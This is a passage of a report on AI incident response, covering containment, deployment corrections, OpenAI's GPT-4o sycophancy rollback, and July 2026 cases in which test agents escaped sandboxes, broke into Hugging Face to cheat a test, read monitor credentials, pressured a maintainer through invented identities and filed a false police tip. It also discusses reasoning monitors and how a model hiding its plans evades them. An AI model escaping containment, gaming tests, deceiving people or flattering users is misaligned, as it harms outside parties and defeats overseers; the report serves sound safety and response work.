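In the scenario, people see only a tenth of the strange answers because software receives the rest, so the complaint rate can reach 3 per cent only when about 30 per cent of all answers are wrong. Complaints will become a weaker signal as customers connect models to other programs and fewer people read the output.

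### Containment

Handlers decide how to contain the incident by weighing the possible damage, the need to keep evidence, the effect on customers and the time each option takes. NIST advises them to choose a containment strategy in advance for each major type of incident, which shortens the decision time *q*.

The checklist in *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, has four immediate steps for a compromised agent. Handlers revoke the agent's passwords and access keys, block its outgoing connections, freeze the queues of tasks waiting to run, and save a copy of its sandbox. They also keep its conversation history, the documents it retrieved and its stored memory, since any of these may explain what it did. Freezing the queues stops any work the agent has scheduled to continue after its session ends.

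Incident handlers may not be able to directly reach an AI system that is operating outside anyone's control. In that case, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends targeting the infrastructure the system needs to operate. Containment can succeed while the system still exists, as long as it cannot act freely. Eliminating the threat is a separate, later step.

Cutting a system off can do harm. NIST describes malicious software that contacts another machine at regular intervals and destroys the data on its host when the contact fails. Stopping an ordinary agent halfway through moving a customer's records could also cause trouble, so handlers need to know what it was doing.

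Waiting to contain an attack is also risky. Handlers sometimes want to let an attacker continue so that they can learn more, but NIST warns that the attacker may break into other systems and that the organisation may be liable. NIST does accept moving the attacker into a sandbox to watch them, if lawyers agree. Researchers who want to study a misbehaving agent could also move it into a sandbox.

### Letting software respond within seconds

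Some failures happen too fast for people to respond. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012. They recommend automatic responses where the threat is clear and a human would be too slow, and manual responses for cases that nobody anticipated.

Xiao and colleagues built an incident response system for AI agents and tested it on agents that write and run code, agents that control a simulated household robot, and agents that use a web browser. A developer writes rules in ordinary language. Each rule specifies a tool, a failure to look for after the agent uses that tool, and how to repair the damage. The agent itself, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5, checks the rule and makes the repair. It then abandons the task and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

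The agents detected more than 90 per cent of incidents. For instance, the household robot caused 143 incidents, detected all of them and repaired 134. On average, the agents took 7 to 12 seconds to recognise an incident and 11 to 26 seconds to respond. They raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, although the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 tasks. Harmless tasks took the robot and the browser agent about 40 per cent longer.

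These results are encouraging, but the tests were favourable because Xiao and colleagues wrote the rules from the same lists of risks that the test tasks came from. The tests therefore show fast detection only for failures that somebody described in advance. For those failures, good hazard analysis can cut the time to detect from days to seconds.

The agent also judges its own actions. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their system depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning and suggest passing doubtful cases to a person. That wouldn't help if the agent hid what it was doing, so such an agent would need a separate monitor.

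The system also could not repair everything. In 18 of the 25 categories of coding failure, Xiao and colleagues recorded no repair because they judged the incident irreversible. Some of these judgements seem too strict, since a person can rewrite a buggy line of code. Others are clearly right, as when the agent posts sensitive files online.

### Removing the cause, recovering and reviewing

In ordinary computer security, engineers remove the cause of an incident by deleting malicious software, disabling stolen accounts and closing the holes the attacker used. They have to find every affected machine, because one they miss can restart the incident. The same work is enough for an AI incident if the cause is an open connection or a stolen password.

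Rollback isn't enough when the cause lies in the model. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and engineers usually cannot find and delete the few responsible for a fault. They can train the model further, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that this takes time and may cause new problems. Training on human feedback, a common method, steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to produce them. Containment may therefore have to last for weeks, so customers must be able to tolerate the temporary measure for that long.

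In computer security, administrators then restore normal service from clean backups and add monitoring, since attackers often return to a target they have breached. An AI developer's backup is an earlier version of the model, which may have the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues set an extremely high bar for bringing back a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. They want outside testers to take part, and they accept that some models should never return. If a developer's agent has entered another company's systems, the developer also cannot restore those systems.

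Staff should review the incident within several days, with everyone who was involved. They establish what happened and when, what information they needed sooner, and which signs to watch for next time. NIST calls this one of the most important parts of incident response and the one that organisations most often omit.

A review of an AI incident should produce new tests. Under the checklist in *SoK*, staff turn each incident into a test that later versions must pass. When Xiao and colleagues stopped their agents from writing new rules after an incident, similar incidents recurred significantly more often. A good review also records the hours staff spent on the incident, which NIST suggests using to justify more funding. Developers could compare those hours with the time they spend on hazard analysis.

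### Deployment corrections for released models

Once customers depend on a model, containing an incident disrupts them too. O'Brien and colleagues therefore propose a range of "deployment corrections" that restrict access to a released model, giving developers options between doing nothing and shutting it down. They list limits on who can use the model, how often, with which features and for what purposes, followed by shutdown, and treat rollback mainly as a fallback for customers. The table lists rollback separately because it needs different preparations.

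| Correction | What staff do | What must be in place beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| User limits | Block certain accounts, or admit only approved ones | A way to identify users, including those who reach the model through another company's product, and a list of essential customers |
| Rate limits | Cap the number of requests, users or applications | Records of normal use, and caps that staff can change at once |
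| Feature limits | Filter outputs, switch off tools or reduce the model's autonomy | A separate switch for each feature, and customers' products that work without it |
| Use limits | Ban the model from high-stakes work | Knowledge of what customers do with the model, and contracts that allow a ban |
| Rollback | Replace the model with an earlier version | An earlier version without the fault, servers to run it, and customers' products that work with it |
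| Full withdrawal | Take the model off the market or cut its power | Customers who can switch to other software or to people, and someone authorised to decide at any hour |

Staff can combine these measures. If someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the developer might limit that model to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous one until the problem is fixed.

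Every measure has a weak point. Limiting access to approved customers doesn't help if attackers can break into their accounts. In another scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, a company rejects this option for that reason. Feature limits can also break products. If a developer halves the amount of text its model can read at once, any customer whose product sends documents over the new limit will get errors, perhaps without knowing why.

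A rollback works only if the earlier version is safe. If the fault arose in the latest update, the previous version is probably safe. But if the fault comes from something that several versions share, such as their training data, going back one version won't remove it. In the Model D scenario, the company leaves its older models switched off until it has checked them for the same behaviour.

Withdrawing a model also becomes harder with time. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientists, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that few other products depended on either by then. They worry that companies will hesitate more once customers have built a model into their services. In some industries, a sudden shutdown could cause deaths.

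They therefore recommend that contracts give the developer the right to restrict a model, make exceptions to any guarantee of continuous service, and require customers in critical sectors to keep a substitute. Partner companies that hold their own copy of the model should agree to follow the developer's decisions. None of this helps with open-weight models, which anyone can download and no developer can recall.

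Developers also need to decide carefully who can withdraw a model. In Toyota's factories any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production, and Amazon lets customer-service staff withdraw a product after complaints. O'Brien and colleagues offer these as examples for AI companies but leave the division of authority to each developer. Commercial pressure discourages companies from giving many employees this power, because a company that withdraws its model loses money and reputation, while a less careful competitor may gain its customers.

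O'Brien and colleagues also see a danger in having good corrections. They fear that competition will push companies to play down risks before release and rely too heavily on fixing problems later, and they call prevention "the best cure". Their framework is a proposal drawn from other industries and illustrated with invented cases, so it offers no evidence of how well the measures work on frontier models.

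### OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update

The best-documented real case is OpenAI's reversal of an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem from 2 May, gives the sequence:

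| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before release | Some expert testers say the model feels slightly off, but OpenAI decides to release it |
| Thursday 24 April | The release begins |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, the problem is clear, and late that night staff change the model's standing instructions |
| Monday 28 April | Staff begin a full return to the previous version |
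| Tuesday 29 April | The return is complete after about 24 hours |

The episode lasted about five days. Detection took about three, and the first containment measure came the same day the problem became clear. The full rollback took around a day because staff wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

OpenAI says the new instructions removed much of the harm but gives no figure. Suppose they halved it, and the rollback took effect a day and a half later. Leaving aside the gradual start, users then had three days of harm at the full rate and a day and a half at half the rate, equivalent to 3.75 days of the original harm. An instant rollback on Sunday night would have reduced this to three days, and detecting the problem after one day, with the same response, would have reduced it to 1.75.

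The rollback succeeded because the conditions were good. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and still had the version it had replaced a few days earlier. Customers had had little time to build anything that depended on the update. The fault showed in ordinary conversations, and nobody was trying to hide it. A model that behaved well whenever it detected signs of a test would have been much harder to catch.

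Rollback could not undo conversations that had already taken place or decisions users had made because of them. According to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a fault that seriously affected a small share of them could have harmed many people. OpenAI has published no estimate of the harm. It was also reporting on its own mistake, though it was frank about what went wrong.

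Much of what went wrong happened before release. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discourage it, but none of its release tests measured it. The general tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a trial liked it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' unease and later called this "the wrong call".

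The cause was the kind of interaction that STPA is used to find. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

In this episode, OpenAI therefore responded effectively to a hazard it already knew about. A test for sycophancy before release could have prevented all the harm, which no improvement in the rollback could have done. OpenAI has since promised to add such a test and to let behavioural problems block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also concluded that its tests would never catch everything and that real use would continue to reveal problems.

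### What response teams still lack

*AI Security Priorities*, which ranked the field's needs with help from more than 20 experts, placed playbooks for AI incidents third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. The cost-effectiveness score accounts for how much effort a project requires and how far others are already working on it. The ranking suggests that incident response is neglected and that a little extra effort there would achieve a lot. But it rests on the judgement of a small group, and the report discloses that some co-authors work for companies that sell AI security or monitoring services.

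The detailed analysis finds that ordinary incident response plans already cover some AI incidents, such as leaks of personal data. It finds no clear methods for detecting, tracing or repairing others, including the theft of a model, tampering with its contents, and misalignment. Teams also lack the software they need to recognise a tampered model, investigate corrupted training data, and automatically isolate a model or return it to a known safe version.

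Existing plans rarely say who does what when several companies are involved. The developer can retrain the model, withdraw access or restore an earlier version. A company that uses the model can disable its own product but has to ask the developer to fix the model. An organisation attacked with the help of the model may need advice on detecting the attack and dealing with the police. *AI Security Priorities* calls for playbooks for each role, with handovers and the authority to take disruptive steps agreed in advance. It also recommends testing the playbooks before companies adopt them widely.

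China's September 2025 guidelines for generative AI services sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and set out measures from prevention to recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the country's first structured attempt at an incident playbook. It adds that Chinese rules so far deal mainly with harmful content and security, and much less with catastrophes.

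American and European rules are more specific about reporting incidents. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents, and the EU's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These deadlines, which Zhang and colleagues compare, help governments react, but a developer can meet all of them without being able to stop its model quickly.

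Companies have published less about their own plans. An article in the online magazine Tech Policy Press (2024) found no detailed plan for incidents after release in the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Mengesha's 2026 comparison still found their frameworks weaker on response than on prevention. Companies may have better private plans, but customers cannot prepare for plans they have not seen. A hospital that uses a model needs to know before an incident whether the developer might withdraw it overnight and which version, if any, would replace it.

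## What the July 2026 incidents showed about both

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic acted on outside systems without the owners' consent. Each organisation was running the agents itself, so no customer or criminal was involved. All three later published accounts, which show how long detection and containment took and help readers judge whether better hazard analysis would have prevented the incidents.

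### Three warnings before the breach at Hugging Face

The largest incident began in OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability. AI agents exploited flaws in a software download service inside OpenAI's research network, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to try to cheat on the test. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

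Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report. The time of the agents' last action at Hugging Face comes from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's report by the IT company noze.

| Date (UTC) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 26 May | Reached the internet through the download service during training | Around this time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
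| Saturday 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network during a hacking test | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test could continue |
| Sunday 5 July | Had overloaded the download service the night before | OpenAI opened a security incident and took the service offline |
| Tuesday 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| Wednesday 8 July | Reached the internet again | |
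| Saturday 11 July | Ran code on Hugging Face's servers | |
| Monday 13 July | Took their last action at Hugging Face, at 14:14 | Hugging Face's security team cut off network access |
| Thursday 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| Sunday 19 July | Gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research servers | OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
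| Monday 20 July | | OpenAI connected the two events and told Hugging Face |

The alert on 19 July came 54 days after the agents first reached the internet, 11 days after they regained access and 8 days after they ran code at Hugging Face. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data.

The 54 days cover more than detection, because a team at OpenAI saw some of the behaviour in late May, soon after it began. That information did not reach people who would act on it. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

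The response to the 27 June alert was a failure of judgement. The on-call staff traced the alert to the hacking test and worked out that the agents were using the download service to exchange messages and reach other machines. They had this largely correct diagnosis two weeks before the breach but let the test continue.

On 5 July the staff responded quickly, opening the incident at 19:50 and bringing a rebuilt service online by 01:16 the next morning, with the known flaw blocked and the shared password removed. The agents were back on the internet 47 hours later by another route, because they were still looking for a way out and the service still gave them one. Keeping the tests stopped would have prevented this, whichever of the two was the main problem.

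Faster detection would have helped Hugging Face only if OpenAI had cut its delay by more than half. The agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July, first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers about 77 hours later, and lost their access after about 134 hours. OpenAI's alert came after 276 hours. Halving that delay would have moved the alert to hour 138, about four hours too late to help Hugging Face. To prevent the breach, OpenAI would have had to notice within about three days.

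An earlier alert would still have protected OpenAI's own systems. Much of the damage there on 19 July happened in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' advice to make plans that the event itself cannot disable applies directly here. OpenAI also took until 23 July to shut down the research model and related models, and found one more copy still running on 29 July.

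All three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came on a weekend, and the breach began on a Saturday. The dates cannot show that thin staffing caused the delays, but they are a reason to test whether a response team works as well on weekends as on weekdays.

OpenAI is the main source for who knew what and when. It hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check key findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the agents but not the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's investigation or its planned remedies, and it does not check OpenAI's report. Still, OpenAI's account is unflattering enough to be credible. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI largely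 agrees, writing in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

### How Hugging Face caught the agents

Hugging Face ended the breach almost six days before OpenAI's alert. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its detection system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and connecting several of them revealed the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity and begun to reconstruct it when OpenAI's staff made contact.

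Detection was good but slow. About 58 hours passed between the first theft of secrets and the agents' last action. Evron, in *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team*, reports from a briefing by the team that its systems raised alerts but gave them the wrong level of urgency. Lee, a co-author of an industry post-mortem, adds in an article for the training organisation SANS that the early probes were individually too weak to reach anyone's threshold for action. OpenAI and Hugging Face both collected the evidence they needed but were slow to treat it as serious.

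Hugging Face's investigators then gave the attack logs to leading commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team had not planned for this. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ran it on their own machines, and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

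Preventive safeguards had hindered the response. OpenAI had switched off such filters for the agents in its test, but they still applied to the people responding to the incident. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider access. Lee argues that a process for granting exceptions cannot replace a model the team has already tested, and Evron recommends setting aside a budget to run it. An open-weight model that can analyse attacks now belongs in a response team's jump kit.

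The rest of the response was conventional. The team replaced stolen credentials, closed the flaws the agents had used, and, by Lee's account, rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass credential replacement among the steps that worked. These steps don't depend on how the attacker got in, so they worked against a swarm of autonomous agents that few security teams had prepared for. This is good evidence for investing in general response capacity.

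Hugging Face's hazard analysis had gaps too. According to noze, an old configuration error gave one shared credential administrator rights over several groups of servers. If the credential had carried only the permissions it needed, the agents would have gained far less access by stealing it.

### Fast containment at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident days later. Its staff ran a hacking challenge for AI agents on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. They left internet access open so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' hacking filters.

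According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of these runs between 25 and 28 July. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes. They ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour, but detecting the incident had taken up to three days.

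The response was excellent, but it did little to protect the people the agents had targeted, because the agents had already approached them. AISI found no evidence of real harm and credits human caution, including the maintainer's refusal and a member of the public who opened suspect code only in a protected environment. It adds that several cases came close to real harm.

AISI says its main error came before the test. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It also had not told the agents what they could and could not do online. It started the test four days after OpenAI announced that agents in a hacking test had broken into Hugging Face, which left little time to redesign the test but enough to postpone it.

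### Anthropic's false police tip

The incident at Anthropic was much smaller and took much longer to detect. On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

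In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The two-month delay was far longer than any at AISI, even though Anthropic had been searching its records closely. After its earlier security incidents, Anthropic had built a classifier to detect models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. Filling in a public web form may fit neither description. It sends almost no data, doesn't break into anything and looks like ordinary browsing, so recognizing it as a problem requires understanding why the agent is doing it.

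Anthropic's case also shows the limits of its earlier reassurance. In its September assessment of incidents in hacking tests, Anthropic wrote that such misbehaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to conduct a cyberattack. The October cases were far milder, but some occurred during internal use rather than in tests.

### Was the failure one of analysis or of response?

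The case for blaming hazard analysis is that OpenAI already had most of the missing safeguards. Its products include instructions that tell agents to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI also monitored models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, on many training runs and most internal coding. None of these safeguards covered the hacking tests.

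OpenAI later ran experiments on what its product safeguards might have done. The instructions and software from its products could reduce the agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, and the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI designed the experiments after it knew what had gone wrong.

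A filter that blocks hacking would have made a hacking test pointless, but a monitor that only reads the agent's reasoning doesn't stop it from showing what it can do. The purpose of the test therefore does not explain why OpenAI left the monitors out. An analyst using STPA would have asked how staff would learn that an agent had reached the internet, and would have found that they depended on general network alarms.

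The choice of tasks was another hazard that staff could have found beforehand. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of these tasks may have been just very hard, but removing the suspect ones, or giving agents a way to report them as broken, would have required little effort.

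AISI found something similar. In some of its runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task. In others, the agent misbehaved even with correct instructions, so fixing the tasks would have reduced the problem but not ended it.

Another test in July failed for a more basic reason. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, told agents they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. The invented target's name matched a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, OpenAI (2026) reported in August. Checking the connection and the name beforehand would have prevented the break-in, which involved no unknown flaw.

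OpenAI's analysis could not have listed the particular flaws, because the agents discovered them. This only partly defends the analysis, because the hazard was a path from a hacking agent to the internet, and the staff knew that the download service had one. They accepted it because some tasks needed software. After the incident, OpenAI removed the service from that environment altogether, so isolation was possible but less convenient. The analysis had gone out of date, as at AISI, because the staff had weighed that inconvenience against what earlier models could do.

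Those who blame the response can point to the three warnings. If OpenAI had stopped its hacking tests on 27 June and kept them stopped, there would have been no breach on 11 July. The on-call staff already knew what the agents were doing, so they only needed a rule that made stopping the default.

Stopping the tests alone would not have been enough, however. OpenAI paused them on 5 July and restarted them two days later with the same kind of agents and tasks, and with a service that could still reach outside. The pause would have prevented the breach only if staff had used it to ask again what could go wrong. The warnings were valuable mainly as material for a new hazard analysis, which OpenAI never carried out.

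The table sets out a judgement of what each measure would have done for the outsiders in the three cases.

| Measure | Hugging Face | People targeted in AISI's tests | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| No path from the agent to the open internet | Prevents the breach | Prevents the contact | Prevents the tip |
| Live monitoring of the agent's reasoning and actions | Probably prevents it, if staff then stop the run | Probably prevents most of it | May prevent it, if the monitor covers small deceptions |
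| Action on earlier warnings | Prevents it, if the tests stay stopped | No earlier warning in AISI's own runs | No published warning |
| Faster containment after the actual alert | No effect | Almost no effect | No effect |

Closing the path does best in all three columns, but it also prevents the most useful work. Faster containment after the alert does worst, because the part of each incident involving outsiders was over or nearly over by then. For agents that act within minutes, money spent on response should go first to detection and to the decision to stop.

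### OpenAI's estimate for its new monitoring

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have "paged our security team more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". The alert would then have come within about 52 hours of the agents regaining internet access, instead of 276. If the estimate is right, a detection tool that OpenAI already had in some form could have prevented the breach.

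The estimate deserves some weight because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning that they were attacking a third party and that this was probably unauthorised, and a monitor doesn't need much skill to catch that.

But OpenAI made the estimate in hindsight. While using monitors to search the records of the incident, it improved their ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. If the present system benefited from that work, the estimate partly reflects how well it detects behaviour it had already been improved to recognise. A fairer test would run the monitors on an unfamiliar incident, such as AISI's, without adjusting them first.

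OpenAI also does not report a false alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many harmless alerts its staff would have to check. A model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning would be harder to catch, no matter how sensitive the monitor is.

Above all, an alert helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, staff received an alert, understood it and let the test continue. A warning a day before the breach would have left ample time to stop the agents, even if the response had taken five and a half hours, as OpenAI's did on 19 July. But the person on call would still have had to choose to stop them. The estimate therefore depends on a change in the rules as much as on the monitor.

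### What the organisations changed

Bills followed the incidents, but the organisations also changed their own practice. The table sorts the main changes by the investment they belong to.

| Organisation | Change | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monitors read the reasoning of all agents that use tools in reinforcement learning and tests, from GPT-5.6 Sol's level upwards | Response: detection |
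| OpenAI | Staff pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | Response: decision |
| OpenAI | Clearer rules say who can stop a run and who can approve its restart, and new tools will halt tests by type | Response: containment |
| OpenAI | Two separate layers of network isolation surround high-risk agents, and OpenAI's own models will regularly attack the defences to find gaps | Hazard analysis |
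| OpenAI | Training rewards agents for stopping safely when a task is broken | Hazard analysis |
| Hugging Face | A severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week | Response: detection |
| AISI | Staff must justify internet access for each test and check that its tasks have a solution | Hazard analysis |
| AISI | Monitors watch tests as they run and can block actions | Both |
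| Anthropic | A classifier blocks an escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person | Both |
| Anthropic | Internal tests no longer have live internet access | Hazard analysis |

Anthropic announced the classifier first and the suspension of internet access later, in its October report. The classifier is hard to label as either hazard analysis or incident response, because someone had to foresee escape attempts to build it, but it detects and contains them as they happen, without a human decision.

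OpenAI's 30-minute rule most directly addresses the company's worst failure. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff now need proof that nothing is wrong to keep a test running, whereas before the incident they needed a reason to stop it. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor's alert, so a dangerous run should stop within about an hour of the alert.

On 19 July, a rule that counted from the alert would have stopped the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents stole the credentials that opened OpenAI's stored secrets at 14:43. The rule would also have stopped the 27 June test that day if it had applied, since the alert was plainly not false. But it covers the most severe alerts, and a network scan might have ranked lower. The revised response plan is supposed to settle such cases with a severity scale that includes agents trying to get past boundaries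 and communicating without permission. OpenAI was still developing that scale in August.

The rule costs money whenever an alert is false. If a pause costs $20,000 in idle computers and staff time, and a breach costs $10 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert would lead to a breach is above 0.2 per cent. But a hundred false alerts a month would cost $2 million, and staff under pressure to finish a test might begin to call alerts false too readily. OpenAI will need to record how often staff call alerts false and how often they are wrong.

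Pausing late disrupted OpenAI's work far more. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. At the end of August, it was still delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

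## Emergency drills

In a drill, a developer rehearses its response to an invented emergency to find out whether its plans work before it has to rely on them. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts, for example, an engineer may have to halt a run at three in the morning, using a command nobody has tried on those servers, while a research manager asks for more time.

### What each type of exercise can reveal

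The US Federal Emergency Management Agency sorts exercises by how much of the response people carry out. Its manual, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), describes a tabletop exercise as a guided discussion of an invented emergency. In a functional exercise, staff do their jobs in real time but usually only simulate moving people and equipment. In a full-scale exercise, several organisations actually send out people and equipment. The manual uses "drill" only for a small test of one operation, though in ordinary speech the word covers all of these.

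A developer's equipment is mostly software, so its functional exercises can use the real alerts and tools on a run it can do without.

| Type | What a developer's staff would do | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Talk through an escape for an afternoon | Two managers each think the other approves shutdowns | Tools that don't work as everyone assumes |
| Single-operation drill | Halt one run | The stop command fails on some servers | Confusion between teams |
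| Functional | Handle an invented escape in real time | Slow decisions, missing passwords | How outsiders would react |
| Full-scale | Respond together with a cloud provider, a targeted company and an agency | Procedures that clash, phone numbers that nobody answers | Problems that come and go, because it costs too much to run often |

Hugging Face's trouble with safety filters shows how tabletop and functional exercises differ. In a tabletop exercise, its investigators would probably have said they would give the attack logs to a commercial AI model, and the discussion would have moved on. In a functional exercise, they would have given the model realistic logs, and it would have refused to process them.

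English hospitals must test their communications every six months, hold a tabletop exercise every year, and run a live exercise and a command-post exercise every three years, according to *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020). A developer whose models and tools change every few months would need to practise more often.

### A drill for a frontier developer

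Suppose a developer wants to know whether its night staff can stop an AI agent that has escaped its sandbox during a hacking test. The drill's planners first set two targets. The engineer on duty should halt every copy of the agent within an hour of the alert, and the developer should warn any affected outside company within two hours.

They then write the scenario, in which an agent gets out through a download service early on a Saturday and logs in to another company's server. The drill should use a harmless script rather than a real agent. The script imitates the agent's traffic and connects to a server that the planners own, so the developer's real monitors raise an alert. An engineer who is not taking part watches for genuine incidents.

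Next, the planners list the injected events, which are developments that controllers introduce during the exercise to force decisions. Controllers also keep the exercise within its limits, while evaluators compare the staff's actions with the plan. Several of the events below resemble what happened at OpenAI in June and July.

| Time | Injected event | Decision for staff | What evaluators record |
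|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | The script reaches the outside server and a monitor raises an alert | Is this an escape or part of the test? | Time until the engineer opens the alert |
| 02:25 | A controller playing a research manager asks for three more hours | Stop the run or wait? | Time until the engineer decides |
| After the halt | One copy keeps running on servers missing from the list | Where else is the agent running? | Time until the last copy stops |
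| 03:15 | Controllers announce that the agent can read the staff chat | How should staff communicate now? | Whether staff have phone numbers on paper |
| 03:30 | A controller playing the outside company asks who is responsible | Who may answer, and what may they reveal? | Time until the company has a full warning |
| 09:00 | The research manager asks to restart the test | What has to change first? | Whether anyone asks for a new hazard analysis |

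Suppose the engineer opens the alert after 12 minutes and takes another 29 to decide, and the last copy stops 49 minutes after that. The time to halt is 90 minutes, half an hour over the target. Finding the last copy takes longest, so the developer should first fix its list of running agents.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an early warning system covering several developers, suggests measuring how long staff take to triage an alert, how widely they apply a fix, how long an intruder stays inside and how good the disclosure is. It also proposes comparing teams that use the system with teams that respond as usual. A developer could compare two versions of a playbook the same way.

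A single success proves little. If staff meet the target in all of *n* drills, the highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean record one time in twenty is

*u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Twelve perfect drills are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent. The developer needs 59 perfect drills to bring that figure below 5 per cent. That would take almost five years of monthly functional exercises, or about 14 months of weekly drills of the stop command alone. The calculation assumes that real emergencies resemble the drills and that staff don't know when a drill is coming.

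After a drill, the evaluators write a report on what went wrong, with an improvement plan. Each correction should have a named owner and a deadline, and the next drill should retest whatever failed.

### Whether drills improve real responses

The United States tightened its rules on nuclear emergency planning after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Plants must now rehearse their emergency plans with state and local authorities, generally every two years. Because the schedule is set by law, a busy operator cannot postpone the exercises indefinitely. It is hard to say how much the exercises would improve a real response, because no American plant has had a comparable accident since.

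Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2014), in *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, note that large public health emergencies are too rare to supply much data, that evaluation of exercises has been inconsistent, and that little research explains what exercise results prove.

In March 2017, Manchester's health services held a tabletop exercise for 108 people, mostly commanders, on a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. A week later, staff practised the plan in real time, with 187 imaginary casualties from an attack on the airport. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed treatment. The health services used the plan that night, although it was unfinished.

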